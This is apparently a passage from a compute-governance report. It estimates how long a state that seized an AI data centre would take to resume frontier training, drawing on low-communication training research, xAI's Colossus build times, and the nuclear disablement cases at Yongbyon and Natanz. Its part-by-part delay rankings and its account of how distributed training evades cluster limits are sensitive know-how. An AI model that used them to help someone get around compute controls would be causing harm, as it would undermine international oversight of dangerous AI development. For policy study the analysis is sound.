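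At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing power as frontier models. One of them was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research. When Lidin and colleagues tested its first version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it scored 24 percent, no better than guessing.

Covenant-72B did much better. Lidin and colleagues trained this 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with an average of 17 participants contributing to each round. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, over links limited to 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving, so their accelerators were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. At that pace the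 whole run would take about 80 days. The model scored 67 percent on MMLU, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some other tests. Meta had trained LLaMA-2-70B in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated that training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and called it the largest published run of this kind. Its compute was nearly half of MIRI's limit, and the participants trained it without a cluster network.

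Google has tested the same approach under better conditions. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided their accelerators into eight groups and used about a hundredth of the network capacity of ordinary training, yet matched its results on models of up to nine billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

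Two features of Google's system would be particularly useful to a host state. The groups can use different generations of chip, so the host could add accelerators it already owned to the ones it seized. And a breakdown stops only the group where it happens. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight separate groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a single large group. An inexperienced operator without the cluster network might therefore recover some of the lost speed by having fewer stoppages.

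Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on tasks and receiving scores, needs even less communication. Most of the work is generating attempts, which distant machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by Prime Intellect that used more than 800 separate machines. A host with a stolen model could probably continue training it this way on unconnected racks.

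### How much removing the network slows the example site

Splitting training into groups adds communication time and also makes each step improve the shared model less, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. This effect grows with the number of groups. Drawing on an earlier study, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing power. If every further eightfold increase has the same proportional effect, 350 racks would need 3.1 times as much computation as a normal cluster. Rahman's simulator gives a less favorable estimate of 15 percent efficiency for 625 groups, or 6.6 times as much computation. The table applies both factors to the example site.

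| Size of run | With the cluster network | Slow links, 3.1 times the computation | Slow links, 6.6 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 22 hours | 46 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.8 days | 18 days | 38 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 91 days | 190 days |

Removing the cluster network would add less than two days to the smallest run and between two and five months to the largest, unless the host found new switches sooner.

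These numbers are uncertain. Rahman's factors come from experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters, and he extrapolates them to 250 times as many groups. Some of his assumptions also make training harder than it would be for a host with seized racks. He studied developers who hide small groups of chips from inspectors and connect them at 100 megabits per second. He found that this setup costs about three times as much as a normal cluster for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At one gigabit per second, such a run needs only 16 groups in his simulator, with an efficiency of 82 percent. A host could easily link racks in one building faster than that with switches from an office supplier.

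Small groups also have little memory, so his evaders have to train models that are too small for the computation they use. At 10²⁶ FLOP, this and the other losses leave them with a model no better than an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce. A Vera Rubin rack has at least five times as much HBM as any of his groups and could probably hold a model with more than a trillion parameters during training, so it would mostly avoid the loss from undersized models.

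The same methods weaken the option of keeping a site's H100s in unconnected groups of 1,000, which might otherwise suit MIRI's agreement. At 40 percent utilisation, one group would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12 days with the 8-bit format and 50 percent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume. Eight groups sharing the work over slow links at 40 percent utilisation would need about five and a half days, even with the efficiency loss given by Epoch AI.

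MIRI changed its proposal in response to low-communication training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original text counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together or had links faster than 25 gigabits per second. Someone could have spread thousands of chips over small sites with slower links and denied that they were working together. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of HBM on any unregistered group, which it expects would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites.

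A single Vera Rubin compute tray has 1,152 gigabytes of memory and slightly more computing power than the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored. Removing both networks from the example site would leave 6,300 machines of about the size that Rahman's evaders use. Using Rahman's figure for 625 groups, 625 of these trays would take about 19 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with seven hours for the full cluster. They might take longer, because copies of smaller models lose more when they diverge. Removing both networks could therefore delay the host by two or three weeks, but only if it failed to get ordinary Ethernet switches sooner.

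### Power and cooling

The electrical equipment inside a rack is easy to remove and fairly easy to replace. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a Blackwell rack with eight power shelves, each delivering up to 33 kilowatts from six power supplies. The owner's staff can replace the supplies by following Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual*. Together the shelves can provide 264 kilowatts, more than the rack is likely to draw, so removing one or two shelves might have no effect. Delta Electronics and several other companies make such equipment. A host could also adapt power supplies from telephone exchanges, which use a similar voltage, though it would need a great many.

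Cooling is harder to improvise. Vera Rubin trays have no fans, so they cannot run without liquid cooling. Companies such as Vertiv and Schneider Electric make the coolant units that pump liquid through the racks and carry its heat away. A host could build a substitute from industrial pumps and heat exchangers, but dirt or the wrong coolant could block the narrow channels over the chips. But Nvidia designed the racks for water at up to 45°C, so in most climates the host would need large radiators, not refrigeration.

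Buyers often wait a year or more for large transformers and switchgear (the heavy switches and breakers that control a site's power supply), which manufacturers build to order. Losing this equipment would be a serious problem for a commercial developer, but a government can take transformers from a factory, connect generators, or move the racks to a building that already has power.

It also does not need to power the whole site. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin accelerator in one of its comparisons, which comes to about 45 megawatts for the accelerators at the example site. Ten racks would need a few megawatts, which a small group of trailer-mounted diesel generators can supply. Ten racks linked by slow connections could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days.

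For a larger run, the host could spread the racks over several sites. Companies have considered something similar for their own reasons. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But the host's choice of buildings would be limited. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot run them without being rebuilt.

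A state cannot find a substitute for a switch tray if Nvidia will not sell one, although it can still train without the tray at reduced speed. Power equipment is easier to replace because, while a transformer may take a year to buy, the state can find a substitute in its own industries. Building a new data centre, which takes about four months at the record pace, would not shorten the delay from missing switch trays, because the new building would lack them too.

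### Ranking the parts

The delays in the next table are estimates based on judgement. They assume that the parties removed only the named part, and removed it from all 350 racks. They also assume that the host has no hidden spares, that Nvidia will not supply the host, and that the host has capable technicians and a reasonably developed industry. The table ranks the parts by the delay before the host could start a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on whatever share of the site it could get working.

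| Rank | Part stored elsewhere | Delay before a 10²⁴ run starts | Delay before the site reaches full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute trays | Indefinite | Indefinite |
| 2 | Processor memory modules | 2 weeks to 3 months | 2 to 6 months |
| 3 | Coolant units | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 4 months |
| 4 | Power shelves | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| 5 | Switch trays and cable cartridges | A few days to 2 weeks | Indefinite |
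| 6 | Transformers and switchgear | A few days to 2 weeks | 1 to 4 months |
| 7 | Cluster network switches | 1 to 5 days, then slower training | 1 to 3 months |
| 8 | Optical modules | 1 to 5 days, then slower training | 2 to 8 weeks |

Processor memory's second-place ranking is the least certain, because it depends on how freely the modules are traded. If other servers in the host country use the same modules, technicians there might equip ten racks within days. Hidden spares would shorten every delay in the table, and they would matter most for small parts that a host could buy for an innocent purpose. A stockpile of coolant pumps or memory modules would attract little attention, while thousands of Nvidia switch trays without accelerators to connect would be harder to explain.

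If other states worry mainly about very large runs, switch trays rise to second place among the parts to store apart. A host without them could still train models, but might never reach the site's full speed. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is already dangerous, the parties would do better to store the processor memory or the compute trays.

Far fewer parts can be stored apart from a site in daily use, because its operators need nearly every part in the table. If the agreement allows them only to run existing models, they can do without the cluster network, and the parties could store its switches and optics abroad from the first day. But after a seizure, the host could connect the racks with ordinary switches and then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

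## How fast a cluster can be assembled: xAI's Colossus

Leaving a cluster partly assembled delays a host only until its technicians finish assembling it. xAI's Colossus in Memphis is the best-known example of fast assembly.

### The Colossus timeline

xAI and Nvidia say that they built the first version of Colossus, with 100,000 accelerators, in 122 days. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, gave this figure on 2 September 2024, when he posted that the cluster had come online that weekend, as Fortune (2024) reported. Counting back puts the start in early May, although Fortune also reports that xAI chose the Memphis site only in June. A press release from Nvidia (2024) repeats the 122 days and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Musk had claimed the same 19 days in an interview around the launch, according to The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment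 record?*

Both companies benefit from the record, and outsiders doubted how much of the cluster was working. Musk said the cluster went live on 22 July. Data Center Dynamics (2024) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centres, that xAI had about 32,000 accelerators then. The site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 5,000 accelerators at the planned 150 megawatts per 100,000, so most of the power had to come from gas generators. Data Center Dynamics also called it unlikely that training had begun, because debugging takes time. In early September, two people who knew about xAI's chip order and power supply said that fewer than half of the 100,000 chips were running, largely for lack of power or network equipment.

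The third figure, 92 days to double the cluster to 200,000 accelerators, is the weakest. It comes from xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, which also gives 276 days from groundbreaking to the doubled size in February 2025. The two building periods add up to 214 days, so xAI's count omits 62 days. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that the site did not become fully operational until May 2025, when its substation began supplying 150 megawatts from the grid.

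xAI did not start from an empty field. According to Research & Development World, it took over an abandoned Electrolux factory with plenty of floor space and some industrial power. Builders had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data centre. xAI instead leased generators and a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Fortune adds that it helped itself to chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company.

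If training did begin around 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July, so xAI spent roughly two months preparing the building and another two months filling it. Each Colossus rack holds 64 accelerators, so xAI needed about 1,560 racks for 100,000 accelerators and brought in about 26 racks a day during the second two months. The estimate of 32,000 accelerators after 19 days gives the same rate. This rate only measures how fast racks entered the building, since many of the chips were evidently not yet running in September.

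A host that seizes a finished hall with the racks still in crates can skip the first two months. If the 19-day figure is right, other states should not count on having more than about three weeks before training starts.

### Colossus 2

xAI's next site took longer. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date the project to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis. By 22 August they could count 119 chillers outside, enough to cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses satellite images and a company filing to date the first cluster of that size to about 19 October. That is seven and a half months after the purchase, nearly twice as long as the first Colossus, though for nearly three times the computing power. It was still fast by the industry's standards. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Oracle, Crusoe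 and OpenAI needed 15 months for what xAI had built by August.

Later stages went faster. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had added a second cluster of 110,000 accelerators by early April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by mid-June. At 72 accelerators per rack, those 220,000 would fill about 3,060 racks. If xAI installed them all in the ten weeks between those dates, it installed about 44 racks a day. The true rate could well be lower. Satellite images show chillers and turbines but not racks, so some of the racks may have been installed before April.

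Colossus 2 does not seem to have beaten the 2024 speed record for building a whole site of about 100,000 accelerators, but xAI can probably fill a building faster now. For a host that already has a finished building, the speed of filling it matters more.

### The steps of assembly

Technicians first have to move the racks into place. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* says a 72-accelerator Blackwell rack weighs 1,360 kilograms, so the host needs strong floors and lifting equipment. Adding crews speeds this up until they have to queue at the loading doors. Assembly time also depends on the number of pieces. The Stack reports that Cerebras, an AI chip company, got its Andromeda supercomputer running in three days in 2022, but it consisted of only 16 very large machines.

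Crews then connect each rack to power and coolant. Kennedy (2024) toured the site for *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, which was sponsored by Supermicro, one of the server suppliers. Each rack has its own power distribution units, and its coolant hoses have quick-release couplings that a technician can attach with one hand. Crews can connect many racks at once. The large water pipes and power cables that serve the whole hall take far more work to install, but a finished hall already has them.

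Cabling takes more labour. Each of the 12,500 servers has nine optical links, or about 112,500 in total, not counting the links between switches. According to Kennedy, workers cut each fibre to length, finished its ends and labelled it. Introl, which installs such systems, claims that an experienced two-person crew can connect the fibre for one Blackwell rack in 2.8 hours with ready-made cables, or 7.5 hours if it makes them on site. At those rates, 50 crews working eight-hour days would need about 10 days to connect 1,390 racks with ready-made cables, or 26 days if they had to make them. The parties could therefore gain about two weeks by removing the cables, unless the host had ordered a set in advance or could find more crews.

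The host then has to get the machines to work together. At Colossus, engineers dealt with mismatched firmware (the basic software stored in each device), bad cables and occasional bit errors in the chips, according to Research & Development World. Once engineers know which firmware version is right, software can install it on thousands of machines at once, so having more workers makes little difference. Extra workers help more with faults inside a single rack, because each crew can take a different rack.

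Some faults appear only when a large part of the cluster is running. Kennedy reports that power demand at Colossus jumped and fell within milliseconds as accelerators switched between computing and exchanging results. This strained the system until xAI put large Tesla batteries between the power supply and the servers. Hiring more technicians would not have revealed the problem earlier. A host that seized a site with the batteries already in place would not have to solve this problem, though it might run into others.

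Full-scale testing has to come last, but much of the smaller-scale testing can happen earlier. Colossus has four halls of about 25,000 accelerators each, divided into groups of 512. Engineers can test one group while other crews are still moving racks for the next.

Kennedy attributes the project's speed to a "surge of experts" working together on site. Nvidia and Supermicro would presumably not send their experts to help a host state after a seizure. A host that had not trained its own crews beforehand would probably assemble racks more slowly than xAI did.

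### Cable-free trays

A Blackwell compute tray took about 100 minutes to assemble, according to StorageReview. Nvidia claims that its cable-free Vera Rubin trays can be assembled 18 times faster, which would take five to six minutes. Bell, an Nvidia executive, told Fast Company Middle East that assembly now takes five minutes instead of two to three hours. Tom's Hardware reporters saw a tray assembled in minutes at an Nvidia laboratory, so the claim is plausible, at least for a demonstration.

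These times are for building a tray from its components, which normally happens in a factory. They would matter after a seizure only if the parties had taken the trays apart. A cluster of 1,390 racks has about 25,000 compute trays. If each technician builds one tray at a time, 200 technicians would need 26 working days at the old speed but a day and a half at the new one. Bell estimates a 95 percent chance of assembling a tray correctly the first time, so the host would still have to find and fix about 1,250 faulty trays. Even with these repairs, dismantling the trays would now delay the host by perhaps a few days, down from several weeks.

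Installing a whole rack may also have become faster. Wccftech reports that installation now takes two hours instead of two days. It applies this to entire data centres, but the figure presumably refers to a single rack. At two working days per rack, 50 crews would finish 25 racks a day, close to the rate at the first Colossus, and at two hours per rack they would finish 200. Real crews will probably finish fewer, partly because the faster trays don't speed up the cabling between racks. SemiAnalysis also says that rack-scale systems have become harder to assemble as Nvidia pushes every component to its limits, and that the modular design is partly a response to this.

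### Starting before the last rack is in place

If a host seized 100,000 Vera Rubin accelerators in crated racks, next to a hall with working power and cooling, it would have about 1,390 racks to install, with 72 accelerators in each. Together they would have roughly four times the computing power of the example site of 100,000 H100s. Installation would take 28 days at 50 racks a day, which is slightly faster than xAI's estimated rate in 2026, or seven days at 200 racks a day.

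The host does not have to wait that long to begin training. One of these racks would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself, so the run needs 100 rack-days of work. If the host adds racks at a steady rate and puts each one to work immediately, the total grows with the square of the time:

rack-days completed = racks added per day × days² ÷ 2

A host that installs 50 racks a day completes 100 rack-days in two days, while one that installs 200 a day takes one day. The table compares a host that waits for the last rack before it starts training with one that starts at once. All times run from the start of installation to the end of training.

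| Size of run | 50 racks a day, waiting for the last | 50 racks a day, starting at once | 200 racks a day, waiting for the last | 200 racks a day, starting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 days | 2 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 9 days | 8 days | 4.5 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 35 days | 20 days | 14 days | 11 days |

For the smallest run, a site that takes four weeks to assemble delays the host by only two days. At 50 racks a day, the host could finish the largest run before installing the last rack.

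The times for starting at once are too short because they leave out firmware, fault-finding and testing. These might add several days at the beginning, when the crews are still learning. Adding racks to a run in progress is less of a problem. The host could stop the run once a day to add new racks, losing a few minutes each time, or train in separate groups, as Google has done, with some loss of efficiency.

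Colossus seems to have started training before it was fully assembled. If xAI had 32,000 working H100s on the day it says training began, they could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP 22 hours later, with two-thirds of the planned accelerators still missing.

### Three states of readiness

The parties could leave the racks installed but unplugged, store complete racks beside an empty hall, or store the compute trays apart from the racks. All three suit an idle reserve such as Plan A's.

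The next table gives rough estimates for the same 1,390 racks. These estimates are judgements based on the rates above, and they assume the host has trained crews, ready-made cables and a hall with working power and cooling.

| State of the cluster | Work left for the host | Delay before a 10²⁴ run starts | Delay before the whole site runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed but unplugged | Connect power, coolant and fibre, then test | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 weeks |
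| Racks stored beside an empty hall | Place the racks, connect them and test | 4 days to 3 weeks | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Trays stored apart, on the same site | The same, plus inserting the trays | 5 days to 3 weeks | 2 to 9 weeks |
| Trays stored apart, in another country | Obtain accelerators first | Indefinite | Indefinite |

Unplugging the racks would do little to delay a small training run. Based on Introl's figure for ready-made cables, 50 crews could connect the fibre for 100 racks in under six hours. Those racks could then perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. Reconnection would be even faster if the labelled cables were left hanging beside each rack, so the parties should at least remove them.

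Crating the racks adds more delay, mainly because someone has to move them and start up equipment that has never run in that hall. The upper estimate of three weeks before a first run is close to the 19 days xAI took. A host that wanted only 100 racks, a fifth of what xAI had apparently installed by then, could probably start sooner.

Storing the trays in a separate building on the same site adds little delay. If two people need 10 minutes to unpack and insert each tray, 100 pairs could insert all 25,000 in about five working days. They could do most of this while other crews laid cables, so the extra step might hardly change the total assembly time. Only moving the trays out of the country would add much delay.

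If the trays have to stay in the host state, the parties could leave the hall unfinished. xAI took about two months to prepare the Memphis factory before the first rack arrived, even with leased generators and cooling. A host in a hurry might prepare a hall as quickly, but it could also move the first hundred racks to an existing data centre with liquid cooling and start there.

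## Nuclear plants disabled by agreement: Yongbyon and Natanz

No government has yet had to restore a seized AI cluster, so we can only judge how long missing switches or crated racks would delay the work. There are real cases of nuclear plants being disabled by agreement. North Korea disabled its plutonium plants at Yongbyon between 2007 and 2009, and Iran dismantled much of its uranium enrichment equipment in the winter of 2015–16, most of it at Natanz. Both governments kept the removed equipment in their own countries, where IAEA inspectors could monitor it, and both later put plants back into operation.

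### What North Korea agreed to disable

At Yongbyon, a fuel plant made uranium rods, a reactor turned a little of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolved the used rods to separate the plutonium for bombs. North Korea shut down all three in July 2007. In October it agreed with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to disable them, which meant physically changing the plants so that they would be difficult to restart while the six governments negotiated about dismantling them. American officials wanted a restart to take 12 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons* (2012).

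The American list had 11 steps. The table shows how far the work had got when North Korea stopped it in April 2009.

| Plant | Step | State in April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Move 8,000 used fuel rods to a cooling pond | 6,400 moved |
| Reactor | Remove the mechanisms that drive the control rods | Not started |
| Reactor | Cut the outer cooling pipes and strip the inside of the cooling tower | Done, and tower demolished |
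| Fuel plant | Remove three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | Done |
| Fuel plant | Remove seven conversion furnaces | Done |
| Fuel plant | Remove two casting furnaces and eight lathes | Done |
| Fuel plant | Make the unused fuel rods unusable | Not done |
| Reprocessing plant | Remove the drive mechanism at the entrance for used fuel | Done |
| Reprocessing plant | Cut two of the four steam lines | Done |
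| Reprocessing plant | Remove the crane and door controls that let fuel rods in | Done |
| Reprocessing plant | Remove the drives of the machines that cut rods open | Done |

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, inspected the work in February 2008, and his account appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). The North Koreans had stored all the removed equipment and could still reverse every step. Hecker estimated that restarting all three plants would take 6 to 12 months at that point, or 12 to 18 months if the North Koreans finished unloading the reactor and also sold or ruined the unused fuel rods.

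North Korea neither bent nor sold its unused fuel rods, which were spares kept in plain view. It had less than a quarter of a reactor load ready to use, plus about 12,000 bare rods made for a larger reactor that it never finished. Workers could probably machine the bare rods to fit and encase them in metal. Hecker thought that bending the rods would delay a restart by several months and selling them would delay it by about a year. North Korea wanted further American concessions before doing either and, according to a slide presentation published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), was asking South Korea for a high price.

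North Korea unloaded the reactor slowly because it used the pace as a bargaining tool. PBS News Hour (2007) reported in November that disabling the reactor should take about two months. Workers began by removing 80 rods a day, which would have emptied it in 100 days. They slowed to 30 a day when shipments of fuel oil from the other governments fell behind, and later to 15. "We are adjusting the speed of disablement to the speed of the five parties," one official told the American visitors. After 17 months a fifth of the rods were still in the reactor. An agreement to take thousands of switch trays out of AI racks would give a host the same opportunity to bargain over the pace, and the host could keep using the racks that still had their trays.

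The steps at the reprocessing plant affected only the entrance, where used fuel comes in. Nobody touched the hot cells, the shielded rooms where machines handle radioactive material, because they still held 80 cubic metres of dangerous liquid waste, which North Korea would need the cells to treat. Hecker expected that North Korea could undo the steps within months.

### The cooling tower

On 27 June 2008, the day after North Korea handed over a declaration of its nuclear programmes, it demolished the reactor's cooling tower with American help and foreign television crews watching. The tower was the most visible part of the reactor, and satellite pictures showed steam rising from it when the reactor ran. Hecker still advised looking for that plume in 2013, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Hecker responds to NKorea's intent to expand nuclear arsenal*.

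The demolition added much less delay than the pictures suggested. By February workers had taken about 240 cubic metres of wood out of the tower, including the internal structure it needed to work, so in June they destroyed an empty shell. The Congressional Research Service estimated that rebuilding the tower would take about six months, but noted that the reactor might be able to get rid of its heat another way. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's chief inspector, suggested in an interview with VOA that North Korea could use river water instead, as a reactor in Syria had done.

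North Korea seems to have taken that route. When the reactor restarted in 2013, 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) identified steam coming from the turbine building. The Financial Express' *IAEA sees signs North Korea reactor may be operating* reported that the IAEA saw cooling water flowing out. Even if rebuilding had taken six months, other crews could have prepared the fuel and reconnected the pipes in that time, so losing the tower probably delayed North Korea by a few weeks at most. It also removed the plume that had been outside analysts' clearest sign of a running reactor. The chillers outside a data centre would make an equally good picture, and a host could replace them with any other equipment that moves heat.

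### How North Korea reversed the steps

North Korea tested the arrangement in September 2008, during a dispute over inspections and its place on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. It had the IAEA's seals and cameras removed from the reprocessing plant, took some equipment out of storage, and told inspectors it would bring in nuclear material in a week, as PBS News Hour's *N. Korea Bars U.N. Inspectors From Nuclear Plant* (2008) reported. But experts thought a restart would take six to eight weeks, because the operators had to check the pipes for leaks and bring in chemicals. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and the equipment was back in storage by November.

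North Korea's second reversal, on 14 April 2009, was final. After the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, it told the inspectors to leave and announced that it would reactivate all its plants. The inspectors removed their seals and disconnected their cameras the next day. The plants have had very different histories since then.

North Korea turned first to the reprocessing plant. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) records that on 25 April, ten days after inspectors left Yongbyon, North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing. In *Is North Korea's Reprocessing Facility Operating?*, Zhang (2009) compared this claim with the usual assumption that a restart would take two to four months, and still thought it likely that the plant was running at full capacity by July.

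Outsiders could not check how quickly the plant restarted, but North Korea's other claims fit a quick restart. It said it had processed more than a third of the rods by 13 June and all of them by the end of August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculated that processing all the rods would take four to six months, and noted that North Korea had done it in under four in 2003. If the restart had taken two months, only 11 weeks would have been left to process the rods. Either the plant restarted within a few weeks or North Korea exaggerated how much it had finished. A quick restart is plausible because workers had practised it the previous September and may have left some of the repairs in place.

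The plutonium from those rods, which the Congressional Research Service estimated at 7 to 8 kilograms, would be enough for at least one bomb. North Korea did not need the reactor or the fuel plant to get it. The disabling team had already helped move four-fifths of the rods to the pond, and North Korea said it removed the rest itself. Removing the rods was meant to slow down the reactor, but it also moved most of the plutonium closer to the plant that could extract it. Packing an AI cluster's compute trays in crates presents a similar problem, because it makes them harder to use on site but much easier to drive away.

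The reactor stayed idle for four years. Hecker's *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) found it on standby and regularly maintained in November 2010, and estimated that North Korea could resume all its plutonium work in about six months. In 2011 the IAEA saw no sign that the tower was being rebuilt. North Korea announced in early April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons* again estimated that this would take six months. The steam appeared on 31 August, five months after the announcement.

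North Korea built a uranium enrichment hall in the fuel plant instead of restoring the plant as it had been. When Hecker visited the rod-making building in 2010, he found about 2,000 centrifuges in the new hall. His hosts told him that construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, and had finished a few days before his visit. He judged that the centrifuges could make up to 40 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year if North Korea rearranged them. After foreign governments had spent 17 months disabling one route to a bomb, North Korea used part of the same site to build another. The public learned of the hall only because North Korea chose to show it.

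| Plant | Forecast restart time | Actual restart | Time after inspectors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant | 6 to 8 weeks, or 2 to 4 months | 25 April 2009, by North Korea's account | 10 days |
| Reactor | 6 to 12 months | Late August 2013 | 4 years 4 months |
| Fuel plant | About a year | Not restored by November 2010 | More than 19 months |

### Natanz, Fordow and Arak

Iran's July 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers mainly concerned centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms that bombs need, and plants connect the machines by pipes into groups called cascades. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, most at Natanz and the rest at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain. The agreement let it keep 6,104 in place. Iran was allowed to enrich uranium to low levels with the 5,060 at Natanz, but not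 to enrich any with the 1,044 at Fordow.

Iran moved the other 13,000 or so centrifuges, with their pipework, to a hall at Natanz where the IAEA monitored them continuously. The removal took roughly ten weeks and was complete by January 2016. Iran could take machines out of the hall only to replace ones that failed.

The stored centrifuges account for only part of the rise in Iran's breakout time, which Moniz put at a couple of months before the agreement and at least a year after it. Iran also sent nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms. Without a stock of partly enriched uranium, even a large number of centrifuges would have needed much longer to produce enough for a bomb.

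The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran waited 14 months before exceeding any of the main limits. It first exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level, which it could do with the machines already running, and then the limits on equipment.

| Date | What Iran did | Centrifuges involved |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Completed the removal of surplus machines | About 13,000 |
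| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | 1,044 available, all still in place |
| November 2020 | Started the first newer-model cascade in the main hall at Natanz | 174 |
| April 2021 | Had six such cascades installed there | Up to 1,044 |

President Rouhani announced on 5 November 2019 that Iran would feed gas into the centrifuges at Fordow, and operators did so four days later. They started with some of the cascades and were using all six by early 2020. The agreement had banned uranium from these machines but left them connected, so the ban provided hardly any physical delay. Unplugging AI racks but leaving them installed would provide similarly little delay.

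Iran took longer to restart centrifuges that it had to reinstall. Under the agreement, it had removed from Natanz about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a newer model several times as productive as the older one. In January 2020 it declared that it would no longer respect any limit on the number of centrifuges, but the first 174 IR-2m machines did not start operating in the main hall until ten months later. A law passed that December ordered the installation of 1,000 within three months, but Iran took closer to five.

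Between November and April, Iran therefore installed fewer than six of these machines a day on average, whereas it had removed well over 150 a day in the winter of 2015–16. Removal was faster partly because a crew can disconnect a centrifuge without caring much whether it will run again. Iran was also negotiating during the installation and had little reason to hurry. It brought back relatively few of the old machines, preferring newer models that produced more in the same space.

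In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, down from about 12 months in 2018. Better centrifuges and a growing stock of uranium already enriched most of the way to weapons grade helped shorten the time. By then, the stored centrifuges made almost no difference to the estimate.

At Arak, Iran had been building a reactor that could have made plutonium for one or two bombs a year. The agreement required Iran to remove the reactor vessel, a part that few countries will sell, and make it permanently unusable on site by filling its openings with concrete. But in January 2019, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, said on Iranian television that Iran had bought a spare set of the vessel's tubes and had not told the other side, because it would have had to fill those with concrete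 too.

Nobody outside Iran has confirmed how complete the set was, and Salehi had a political reason to boast, since critics at home accused him of giving the reactor away. Iran did not rebuild the original design. But if Salehi was telling the truth, the concrete destroyed only one of Iran's two copies of the part, and the inspectors who certified the work had no way to know about the other.

### How much of the delay was technical

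The longest delays in these cases were mostly political. North Korea's reactor stood idle for four years and four months after the inspectors left, but it restarted five months after the government announced that it would run again. For the rest of that time, North Korea had other priorities, including a new centrifuge plant. The whole period is therefore a very loose upper limit on the technical delay.

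Five months is a better estimate, but not an exact one. North Korea could have done some of the repairs quietly before April 2013, in which case the work took longer than it appeared. But some of those five months would have been needed even without the disabling.

An earlier restart gives some idea of how large that part was. From 1994 to 2002, an agreement froze the same reactor by putting seals on the plant, but no equipment was removed to delay a restart. North Korea began breaking the seals on 21 December 2002 and said less than seven weeks later, in early February 2003, that the reactor was running. Subtracting those seven weeks from the five months leaves about three and a half months of delay for everything the disabling teams did to the reactor, including the tower. American officials had hoped for 12 months. The reactor was ten years older by 2013, so its age may account for some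 of the three and a half months.

The forecasts were fairly accurate for the reactor, for which Hecker repeatedly estimated six months. If North Korea's account is true, the estimates of two to four months for the reprocessing plant were much too long. They assumed that the operators would test carefully before putting radioactive material through pipes that had been out of use for nearly two years. A government in a hurry may accept more risk than a foreign engineer would. Planners who estimate how long a host needs to test a seized cluster should allow for that, especially since a coolant leak would endanger only a few racks, while a radioactive leak could endanger a town.

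Iran's record is harder to use because Iran never tried to restore everything at once. The four days at Fordow are close to a true technical delay for equipment that was still connected. The five months at Natanz are an upper limit on the time needed to install roughly 900 machines, because Iran was also bargaining over whether to stop.

### Spares, bottlenecks and seals

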